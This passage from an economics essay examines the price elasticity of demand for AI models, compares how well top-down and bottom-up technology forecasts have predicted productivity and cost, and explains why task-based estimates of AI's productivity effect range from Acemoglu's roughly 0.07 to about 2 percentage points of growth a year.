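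The data contain about 32,500 observations, each giving one company's price and token sales for one model on one day in 2025. The estimated elasticity was 0.55 with no adjustment for differences between models. Comparing only companies that host the same model raised it to 1.08. Also adjusting for lasting differences between the hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11.

These figures measure how much a host's sales respond to its own price, and some of the sales it gains come from competitors. If every host cut its price at once, each would win fewer customers from the others, so total use should respond less. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the whole market's elasticity is probably below one in the short run, with "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects".

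The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 percent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. The customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, who may react to prices differently from a bank or a hospital.

When prices fall as fast as AI prices have, small differences in the elasticity of demand around one have a large effect on total spending. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the price of AI models on OpenRouter fell by 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026, after adjusting for capability, speed and other features. If that continued for five years, total spending would rise by 86 percent with an elasticity of 1.1 and fall by 46 percent with an elasticity of 0.9, and the data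 can't distinguish between these two elasticities.

### The case for a higher long-run elasticity

Daily price differences can't capture decisions that take a company months or years. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the possibility of a Jevons effect over longer periods. Redesigning a business around AI takes much longer than switching between models, and even switching is slow. Zhang and Zhang estimate that only about a third of the eventual response arrives within three weeks, and two-thirds within about two months.

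Pricing gives another reason to think short-run estimates are too low. If a company's sales had an elasticity below one, it could raise its price, sell less and still earn more revenue at a lower cost, so a profitable company would not leave its price there for long. Zhang and Zhang calculate from observed profit margins that AI companies act as if the elasticity for their own models were about 1.4 to 1.9. Like the estimates from OpenRouter's hosts, this range includes customers won from competitors, so it doesn't show that demand across the whole market is elastic.

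While the quality-adjusted price of AI was falling by 71 percent a year, OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's grew about 4.5-fold each year, according to figures that Zhang and Zhang cite. If lower prices alone had caused this growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.9 for OpenAI and 2.2 for Anthropic. The true response to price is probably smaller, because many people had only just heard of these products and newer models could do work that earlier ones couldn't do at any price.

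Customers have also spent much of the saving on better models, as the stable average price per token showed. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, as quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, Demirer and colleagues compare this to the history of personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their capability grew enormously. Upgrading sustains spending even if the number of requests doesn't change. In another passage, quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, they write that the applications needed to turn AI models into usable products "remain in their infancy" in most industries. If so, most of the eventual demand can't appear in today's data.

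Some new models seem to have expanded the market. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, and other popular models lost few customers. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, mainly replaced its predecessor. This evidence is only suggestive, because Demirer and colleagues had no comparison group and a single large app joining OpenRouter around then could have produced the same pattern.

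The most ambitious argument is that cheaper AI changes how people build software. Zhang and Zhang present a model in which developers respond to lower prices by letting AI agents reason for longer, keep more information in memory and use more tools. Each job then needs more tokens, so demand for computing can grow faster than the price falls. In practice, the average request from a coding agent on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October.

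But when Zhang and Zhang tested whether lower prices had caused longer requests, they couldn't establish whether the effect was positive or negative, because the sign of their estimates depended on the method. Agents may be using more tokens mainly because newer models can handle longer jobs.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) goes further and argues that demand for computing has no natural saturation point, because more computing lets a model reason for longer and give better answers. The argument is theoretical and depends on buyers continuing to find the improvement worth the cost. By mid-2026 some had started to object. Citadel Securities describes reports of unexpectedly large bills and says that Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also sees signs of customers moving to cheaper models for routine work.

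A long-run elasticity above one is therefore plausible for AI as a whole, but nobody has measured it. The elasticity will also differ between uses. A company can translate its existing documents only once, while it may keep finding new software to write, so a single elasticity for AI would average over markets at very different stages of saturation. A task model can give each use its own elasticity and lower it as the use approaches saturation, although the forecaster would have to guess the saturation point for most uses.

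## Which method has predicted better

A fair comparison needs a top-down and a bottom-up forecast of the same quantity, for the same technology and the same future date, made at about the same time. Enough years must also have passed to check both forecasts. Almost no pair of forecasts meets these conditions. Damodaran forecast Uber's revenue, while Frey and Osborne scored what computers could do, so we can learn little about the methods by comparing their errors. Aghion and Bunel applied both methods to AI and productivity, but most of the decade they forecast is still to come.

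Researchers rarely test even a single method against later data. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for studies that extrapolated trends in technological performance. They found 5,498 publications, of which 327 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. Only 25 of those both explained their methods and data clearly and tested their forecasts on data the researchers had held back.

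The closest thing to a fair comparison is between forecasts of how computers would affect US labour productivity. Some economists forecast growth from the aggregate trend, others added up the contributions of different industries, and official statistics show what happened.

### Computers and the productivity boom

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, examined the puzzle in 1994 with growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources. For any one kind of equipment,

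contribution to output growth = share of national income that the equipment earns × growth rate of its stock

In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that computers had added 0.21 percentage points a year to US output growth between 1980 and 1992, when output grew by 2.27 percent a year. They did not find this small contribution puzzling, because computers were still a very small part of the country's capital. Their calculation is bottom-up, since it starts from one kind of equipment, but it measured past growth rather than forecasting future growth.

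When Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, repeated the calculation, the contribution had more than doubled.

| Computer hardware | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Yearly growth of the stock | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution to yearly output growth | 0.24 points | 0.62 points |

US labour productivity growth was about one percentage point higher in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. Oliner and Sichel attributed two-thirds of this increase to companies using more information technology and to more efficient production of computers and their chips.

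The new calculation supports the 1994 result, since it also gave a small contribution for the years before 1996. But anyone who had used the 1994 result as a forecast would have missed most of the boom, because the income share and the growth rate both rose. A break-even calculation at today's costs has the same weakness.

Economists who use growth accounting can also disagree about the past. Oliner and Sichel compared four estimates of how much computer hardware had contributed to economic growth in periods ending in 1998, which ranged from minus 0.27 to 0.82 percentage points a year. The negative estimate came from a model that subtracts the cost of disruption when companies install new machines.

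Top-down forecasters did no better at predicting the boom. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) collects forecasts made at the time. In January 1997, the US Congressional Budget Office expected productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year for the next decade. A purely statistical estimate of the trend, based only on data available in 1997, was 1.0 percent. Productivity actually grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1998 to 2007.

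Some of that error came from bad data. Official statisticians first estimated productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent, then raised the estimate to 1.9 percent a year later and to 2.7 percent by 2007. Forecasters who extended the trend in early 1997 were using data that understated recent growth.

Magazine writers, meanwhile, were announcing a "new economy". They extended a different trend, the spread of computers and networks, and correctly predicted that productivity would grow faster. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, also thought in 1996 that computers might raise productivity before the end of the century. But the predictions that Jorgenson and colleagues quote contain no growth rates, so we can check only their direction.

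### Forecasts before the slowdown

By January 2001, after several strong years, the CBO had raised its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.2 to 2.7 percent. Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, forecast 2 to 2.75 percent for roughly the next decade. Their model has separate sectors for computers, software, communications equipment and semiconductors, plus one for all other businesses. It adds up each sector's productivity gains, weighted by size, and calculates how much extra investment they would bring. Among productivity forecasts with known outcomes, this is the closest to a bottom-up forecast, although it starts from industries instead of tasks. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002) used a similar approach and expected 2.21 percent, with a range from 1.33 to 2.92.

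*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) lists several forecasts from 2007. One came from an updated version of the sector model. Another came from James Kahn and Robert Rich, whose statistical model is top-down because it looks for switches between fast and slow growth in aggregate data. These two forecasts cover the same quantity and period, so this pair best meets the conditions for a fair test.

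The table compares the forecasts with averages calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth*. Each average covers ten years, starting in the year after the forecast.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1997 | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| CBO | 2001 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Oliner and Sichel's sector model | 2002 | 2 to 2.75% | 2.1% |
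| Updated sector model | 2007 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Kahn and Rich's statistical model | 2007 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| CBO | 2007 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2007 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Robert Gordon | 2007 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Starting each period a year earlier would raise the actual figures for the 2001 and 2002 forecasts by about 0.3 points and hardly change the others.

In 2007 the sector model was 0.2 points closer than the statistical model, but both were too high by at least one point. The 0.2-point difference is far too small to show that one method is better. When Kahn and Rich reran their model in 2013, its 75 percent range for growth five years ahead extended from just below zero to about 4 percent.

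The 2008 financial crisis may explain part of the shared error, although productivity growth had started to slow before the crisis. Forecasters were still too optimistic after seeing the slowdown. The 2013 version of the sector model forecast growth of 1.8 percent a year, and the other forecasts averaged 1.9 percent, but productivity grew by only about 1 percent a year from 2013 to 2018. Byrne and colleagues had warned that almost all analysts had missed the major shifts in growth over several decades, and that nobody should expect better in future.

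The sector model failed mainly because it covers only a small part of the economy in detail. Between 1995–2004 and 2004–2012, yearly productivity growth fell by 1.5 percentage points. IT's contribution fell by 0.86 points and efficiency gains outside the IT-producing industries fell by 0.84 points, partly offset by small increases elsewhere. The modellers had no theory of the efficiency gains outside IT, so they assumed values between those of past good and bad years. Jorgenson and colleagues did much the same in 2007, using the average for 1990 to 2005, and forecast growth of 2.5 percent. Actual growth was close to their pessimistic scenario of 1.4 percent, though their forecast covered a somewhat broader part of the economy. Both forecasts looked bottom-up but depended heavily on extrapolating an aggregate.

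A much cruder top-down forecast would have done slightly better. Byrne and colleagues put average productivity growth since 1889 at 2.25 percent a year. Forecasting that rate each time would have produced errors of about 0.6 percentage points in 1997, 0.2 in 2001 and 0.9 in 2007, compared with the CBO's 1.7, 0.3 and 1.0. Three overlapping decades are a small sample, and the long-run average includes some years that came after the forecasts. Still, the comparison suggests that the CBO gave too much weight to recent growth, especially in 1997.

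### Studies that score many forecasts

Other researchers have collected hundreds of technology forecasts and compared their accuracy by method. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine forecast attributes and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early.

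A related 2012 study for the US Department of Defense, now associated with the consultancy BryceTech, had similar results. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods did better than random guessing. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, so knowing the method and horizon helps only a little. The two studies come from the same line of research, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also leave out forecasts too vague to check.

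A forecast's accuracy may also depend on its subject. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists later judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computing and communications correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright suggested that steady trends such as Moore's law might have made computing easier to predict.

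Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains why such scores are hard to interpret. Eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45 percent of the full list counted as accurate. Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90 to 95 percent. Many of the forecasts were vague, and nobody had asked other experts at the time how likely each one seemed, so there is no baseline for comparison. One of the best-rated forecasts from 1967, "pervasive business use of computers", included no estimate of how much computers would add to productivity or when.

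A less formal review by the blogger Luu seems to contradict the finding that trends predict best. Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and scored Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent, although Kurzweil had claimed 86 percent. Kurzweil relied on exponential trends, but he applied them very widely and sometimes exaggerated them. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and predicted that it would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu puts the actual annual increase at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. People with detailed knowledge of an industry did better in this review, but Luu chose them from memory, which favours people remembered for being right. The two findings are compatible if trends are useful mainly when they are measured carefully.

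None of these studies compares top-down with bottom-up forecasting, and their categories don't match that distinction. A forecaster can extrapolate the size of a market, which is top-down, or the cost of a solar module, which can go into a bottom-up forecast. An expert can likewise guess the growth of a whole industry or judge a single task, as Langlotz did for radiology. So the good record of quantitative methods doesn't show whether to start from an aggregate or from its parts.

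### When adding up parts helps

In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), the economists Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches compared predicting a total with a single equation to adding up predictions from separate equations for each of its parts. Separate equations use more information and should in theory predict the total better, but economists know too little about individual companies or regions to get every equation right, and some of the mistakes cancel out in the total. Grunfeld and Griliches proposed predicting the total both ways and choosing the method with the smaller squared error.

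Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) extended this test and applied it to employment in 40 British industries. Even within one country's employment data, the better method depended on which total was being predicted. Separate equations for each industry did much better for the whole economy, while a single equation did slightly better for manufacturing.

Adding up parts works best when their errors are unrelated. Suppose a forecaster adds up the savings on n equally large tasks. The estimate for each task has a typical error of s, and ρ is the correlation between the errors for any two tasks. The typical error of the total is then

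s × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

If a forecast adds up 100 tasks with an error of 50 percent on each, the total is off by only 5 percent when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the total is off by about 17 percent, and even a million tasks would reduce that only to 16 percent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the total is off by 50 percent, so dividing the work into tasks doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

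In AI forecasts, the same assumption often affects every task. A forecaster who expects too much of a future model will probably overestimate what it can do in accounting, law and software together. Using O\*NET's 19,000 tasks therefore gives much less protection against error than it would if the errors were independent.

### When multiplying factors hurts

Task forecasts also multiply several factors. A simple one might use the share of work that AI could do, the fraction of that work worth automating, the saving on each task, and the share of companies that adopt AI. If all four factors were 1.5 times too high, or all four 1.5 times too low, the forecast could be off by a factor of about five.

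Errors in a product are easiest to combine as logarithms. An error of a factor of 1.5 has a natural logarithm of 0.405. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four errors of this size give 2 × 0.405 = 0.81, which is a factor of e^0.81, or about 2.25. If all four errors go in the same direction, the factor is 1.5^4, or about 5.

A central forecast of a 1 percent gain in productivity would then have a range of about 0.4 to 2.25 percent if the errors are independent, and 0.2 to 5 percent if they move together. The second range is probably more realistic for AI. If models improve faster than expected, they can do more tasks, more of those tasks are worth automating, and companies have more reason to adopt AI.

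Top-down forecasts have fewer factors, but errors in one of them, the growth rate, compound. If a forecaster assumes that a market will grow by 6 percent a year and it grows by 16 percent, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.5 after ten years. This mistake causes a slightly larger error than the four independent mistakes do in the task forecast.

Splitting a problem into factors can still help if people know more about the factors than about the answer. In a 1975 experiment by J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon, people estimated better when they worked through a problem's parts than when they guessed the answer directly. The benefit was greatest for problems they knew little about. But they estimated facts that someone could look up, so the result may not apply to forecasts in which every factor lies in the future.

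Forecasting each factor separately also makes a forecast easier to check. Anyone who checked only the profit in Damodaran's 2014 forecast for Uber would have missed his large errors in revenue and profit margin.

### Which method suits which quantity

The evidence, including the solar record, favours forecasting unit cost by extending a measured trend, at least for technologies with a long history of falling costs.

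Neither method has a clear advantage in predicting revenue. Extrapolating market size over a decade has a poor record in new industries, but there is no comparable set of bottom-up revenue forecasts to compare it with. Forecasting from uses and prices at least requires an explicit assumption about how strongly demand will respond, which a market growth rate leaves implicit.

Task exposure alone isn't enough to forecast adoption. Comparing costs should help, but nobody has yet tested a large set of break-even forecasts against a decade of actual adoption. Fye et al.'s results suggest asking experts whether a use will become practical and using data from earlier technologies to estimate when, though their study didn't test that combination.

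For productivity, the long-run average is a better starting point than the last few years of growth, and any forecast needs a wide range. Adding up contributions is most useful for working out what it would take for growth to depart from that average. In the late 1990s, for example, computer hardware accounted for only 1.8 percent of income, so its stock had to grow by 36 percent a year to add about 0.6 percentage points to output growth.

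## Estimating AI's productivity effect from task savings

Most bottom-up forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use some version of a formula that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. But their results range from less than 0.1 to about 2 percentage points of extra growth a year, because forecasters disagree about which numbers to enter.

### Hulten's theorem

Hulten's theorem converts savings on single tasks into a productivity gain for the whole economy. To a first approximation,

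growth in TFP = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving on the task)

If a task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and gets 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same labour and capital.

When a task gets cheaper, companies also use more of it, workers change jobs and other prices change. The formula leaves out these effects, which Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, argues is acceptable for small changes. In a competitive economy, companies have already put workers and equipment where they earn the most, so an extra hour of work is worth about the same in every task. Moving a few hours from one task to another therefore adds almost no value.

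The approximation fails for large changes because it counts only the saving on what people already buy. In the town example, when the price of translation falls from $10 to $1 a page, the theorem gives a gain of $9,000, but the true gain is about $15,000 if the demand elasticity is constant at 0.6.

The theorem also assumes competitive markets. If some companies charge far more than their costs, some workers would be more valuable elsewhere, and moving workers can cause gains or losses that the formula leaves out.

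### Acemoglu's calculation

To apply the theorem to AI, Acemoglu needed the share of GDP that AI will affect within ten years and the average cost saving on that work. He split each into two factors:

TFP gain = share of work exposed × share of that work worth doing with AI × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

Other forecasters have mostly used the numbers from his working paper:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

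Total factor productivity would be 0.7 percent higher after ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. In the published version, labour's share is 0.535 and the ten-year gain is 0.66 percent.

The exposed share comes from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge how much of each task in the O\*NET database AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks scored above 50 percent and weighted each occupation by its total pay.

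The 23 percent is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate of the share of vision work that was worth automating. Acemoglu applied it to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and he admits that this is "not an innocuous step". The estimate is based on costs at the time, so applying it to the next ten years means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. As a check, he raised it to 30 percent, a figure from a scenario where costs fall by 10 percent a year, and the TFP gain rose to about 0.9 percent. He considered even a 10 percent annual fall "quite aggressive", since programming and data cost money too.

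The labour saving is the average of results from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a 14 percent improvement among customer service staff who had an AI assistant. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster, because the task suited the software unusually well. Including it would have raised the TFP gain to 0.89 percent.

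The formula includes labour's share because Acemoglu treats the experimental results as savings on wages, not on buildings and equipment.

To get from TFP to GDP, Acemoglu adds the effect of extra investment. If the capital stock grows in step with output,

GDP gain = TFP gain / (1 − capital's share of income)

With a capital share of 0.43, the 0.66 percent gain in TFP raises GDP by 1.16 percent over ten years. A fuller model of how companies invest in automation puts the GDP gain at 1.56 percent. Acemoglu warns that the additional 0.4 percentage points don't make people better off, because they have to consume less to pay for the extra equipment.

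### Why Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times higher

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and the same labour share as the working paper, but changed the other three inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

| | Acemoglu's working paper | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
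| Share of that work worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

On a log scale, the exposed share accounts for about half of the gap, and the share worth doing with AI accounts for about a third.

The 60 percent exposure figure is the weakest of the new inputs. It comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks that people do. A job can depend heavily on abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI can't do. Another study that Aghion and Bunel cite rated tasks and found only 18.5 percent of work exposed in rich countries. If Aghion and Bunel had kept Acemoglu's exposure figure and changed only the other two inputs, they would have estimated 0.23 points a year.

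Aghion and Bunel have a stronger objection on cost. They argue that Acemoglu's figure for the share of exposed work worth doing with AI, 23 percent, allows for no fall in the cost of AI over a decade. Their own figure of 50 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues' projections, using an estimate that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent within ten years.

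The assumed 50 percent fall in cost may be too large for vision tasks, since engineering and data may not get cheaper as fast as computing. It may be too small for language tasks, because a company that uses a general chatbot for its correspondence doesn't need a custom system. Assuming some fall in cost is still more realistic than assuming none.

Aghion and Bunel averaged all three experiments to estimate the labour saving. They also used a later result from the customer service company, where the improvement grew from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent after a few months.

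Their estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The low end uses the lowest value they found for each input and almost matches Acemoglu's result. The high end assumes that 68 percent of work is exposed to AI and that 80 percent of that work is worth doing with it.

### What other forecasters changed

Some of the disagreement about exposure comes from different readings of the same data. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast, Arnon used the same ratings as Acemoglu but found that 40 percent of work was exposed, compared with Acemoglu's 20 percent.

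The ratings sort tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to the middle category, in which AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read this score as 50 percent of the work and excluded the whole category. Arnon included it with a weight of 70 percent, the midpoint of the range, which follows the original definition more closely. Acemoglu's estimate of exposure therefore looks too low on his own data. Correcting it would double his estimated TFP gain to about 1.3 percent.

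Arnon started with Acemoglu's 23 percent and a labour saving of 25 percent, let both rise over time, and assumed gradual adoption. He forecasts that AI will raise TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by 3.7 percent by 2075. The boost to annual TFP growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. Arnon assumes that the average labour saving will reach only 40 percent in the coming decades, which is cautious because some early experiments already found savings that large.

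OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief used the share of firms that adopt AI instead of the share of work worth doing with it. *Miracle or Myth?* (2025) presents their forecast, which the OECD first published in 2024. They assumed that 23 or 40 percent of firms would use AI after ten years, based on how electricity, computers and the internet spread, and that AI would improve productivity by 30 percent on each exposed task. They calculated the gain for each industry, then added up the gains using a model of how industries buy from one another. This produced the range mentioned earlier of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

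The OECD forecasts also leave out labour's share of costs. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees a computer and an office, so the whole 30 percent counts as a gain in TFP. Leaving out labour's share nearly doubles the result compared with Acemoglu's method. This is reasonable if companies find another use for the freed equipment and office space, but less so if they go unused.

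In the same paper, they forecast separately for each G7 country. Their slow adoption path follows electricity, the medium path follows computers and the internet, and the fast path follows mobile phones. In their forecast, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Highly exposed industries such as finance, software and professional services make up about a quarter of the US economy, compared with around 15 percent in Italy and Japan. American and British firms also adopt AI faster in the forecast. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a later version covering 65 US industries, estimates that AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

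Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs assumed that AI would eventually automate all exposed work, which they estimated at 25 percent of US work. They judged 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O\*NET to be exposed, and counted only tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. The share ranged from 14 to 27 percent when they assumed weaker or stronger AI, and rose to 35 percent when they combined AI with robots.

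Goldman Sachs later compared its forecast with Acemoglu's and attributed more than 80 percent of the gap to two differences, according to Investing.com's *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*. The bank's economists expect AI to automate 25 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's calculation. They also count the gains from workers moving to other jobs and from new tasks.

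The second explanation is only partly right. Acemoglu's model already assumes that everyone keeps working, so the time AI saves goes into producing something else. But he leaves out any gain from new tasks that are more valuable than the old ones.

The forecasts also differ in timing. Goldman's economists agreed with Acemoglu that many tasks may not be worth automating within ten years, but said much of the benefit could come later. They expected labour productivity to rise by 15 percent in total, but BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that one of them, Joseph Briggs, expected only 9 percent in the next decade.

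The table shows yearly effects, with ten-year totals divided by ten. The Goldman Sachs figure applies to the ten years after AI has become widespread.

| Forecast | Work exposed | Share of exposed work where AI is used | Saving or gain per task | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year | GDP, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, published version | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 | – | 0.12 |
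| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 | – | – |
| Arnon, to 2035 | 40% | 23%, rising | 25%, rising | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 forecast | varies by industry | 23% or 40% | 30% | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | – |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, US | varies by industry | 30% to about 60% | 30% | – | 0.4 to 1.3 | – |
| Hatzius and colleagues, US | 25% | 100% | – | – | 1.5 | – |

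### Savings that grow as models improve

The experiments behind the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel all used AI from 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how task savings change as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 models with different release dates.

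People with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, mainly because they finished faster. A model released a year later cut the time per task by about another 8 percent. Merali extended this trend for five years, to the middle of the decade, and calculated how much more people with AI would then produce per hour than people without it:

1.813 / 0.92^5 − 1 = 1.75, or 175 percent

He combined this with Acemoglu's exposure and labour share, and dropped the 23 percent because running a model costs very little compared with professional wages:

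0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 0.199

The result is a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, or 2 percentage points a year. Merali calls it a gain in GDP, although the formula gives the gain in TFP.

This calculation uses the increase in output where Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving. The two are nearly the same for small changes, since a worker who needs 10 percent less time can produce 11 percent more, but they are very different for large ones. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work, and a 64 percent saving would give a TFP gain of about 7 percent.

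Even if AI did all the exposed work for free, companies would save only 0.199 × 0.57, or about 11 percent, of what they now spend. Merali gets 20 percent only by valuing all the extra output at today's prices, which assumes buyers would want almost three times as many reports and analyses at the same price. If total spending on this work stayed the same, the gain would be about 12 percent.

The same confusion affects the smaller forecasts, but it lowers their estimates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out in the *Supplemental Appendix* to their 2026 paper that both Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's average time savings with increases in output. The 40 percent time saving in the writing experiment corresponds to 67 percent more output per hour. Converting all the results to output per hour raises the average gain across seven experiments from 37 to 57 percent, or from 31 to 41 percent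 without the programming studies. The OECD's 30 percent is conservative compared with either converted average.

The larger problem with Merali's estimate is that he counts the price of running a model but leaves out the cost of integrating it and the companies that don't adopt it. If the saving were 64 percent on half of the exposed work, TFP would rise by 3.6 percent over ten years.

The trend is also uncertain. The 8 percent estimate is barely statistically significant, and Merali extrapolates from about three years of models. For tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the yearly improvement was 4.8 percent and could have been due to chance. But participants used the models only through a basic chatbot with little access to tools, so these results probably understate what the same models could do with better software.

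### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Acemoglu expects even his 0.66 percent estimate to be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, success is simple to measure and depends directly on the person's actions. A short piece of code either works or doesn't, so a model can learn from the result.

Finding the cause of a persistent cough is a hard task because many conditions can cause one, the answer depends on the patient's history, and no large dataset records which diagnoses were correct. A model has to learn from what doctors do, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor and to raise productivity less than it would on easy tasks.

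Acemoglu and an assistant classified 500 tasks by hand as easy or hard and trained an algorithm to sort all 4,089 exposed tasks. About 73 percent of the exposed work, weighted by pay, was classed as easy. Nobody had measured the labour saving for hard tasks, so he assumed 7 percent, half of what the customer service experiment found. This lowered the estimated TFP gain to 0.53 percent.

This is a reduction of only a fifth. Even if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would be about 0.48 percent. The distinction between easy and hard tasks therefore explains little of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and the others, although it would matter more in a forecast that applied the experimental savings to most of the economy.

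Experiments may also overstate savings because of how researchers run them. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that participants work on narrow tasks, are prompted to use AI and often get training. In one survey, only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained to use AI. Acemoglu adds that companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. He cites a model in which the gains from digital technology take at least 20 years to appear.

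### Assistance and full automation

A stronger reason to think the measured savings are too small is that the experiments tested people working with AI, so they can't show what an employer would save if AI did the whole task. Acemoglu thinks 27 percent is still a fair estimate, because companies that installed robots saved about 30 percent of labour costs. But a robot is expensive and does the work of a few people, while a company can use the same software for thousands of tasks at little extra cost. If AI did all the work in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks for almost nothing, the TFP gain would be about 2.5 percent.

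Merali also had experts grade work that the models did without human help. On tasks that needed no other software, people without AI averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and people with AI averaged about 4.35 regardless of how good the model was. The best models scored above 6 on their own, so the people using them made the work worse. An employer might therefore gain more from letting AI do such tasks alone. But these tasks were short and came with complete instructions, whereas much of a consultant's job is finding out what the client needs.

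Exposure scores also miss work that only later models can do, because Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by what the language models of 2023 could do, with or without extra software. But higher exposure alone would not lead to rapid growth in Acemoglu's formula. Even if all work were exposed, with his other inputs unchanged, the formula would give a TFP gain of only 3.3 percent over ten years.

Better and cheaper AI would increase several inputs together. Acemoglu changed them one at a time, and each change raised his result to about 0.9 percent. Using Arnon's 40 percent exposure, Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent and the 36 percent average saving that Acemoglu gets from all three experiments gives

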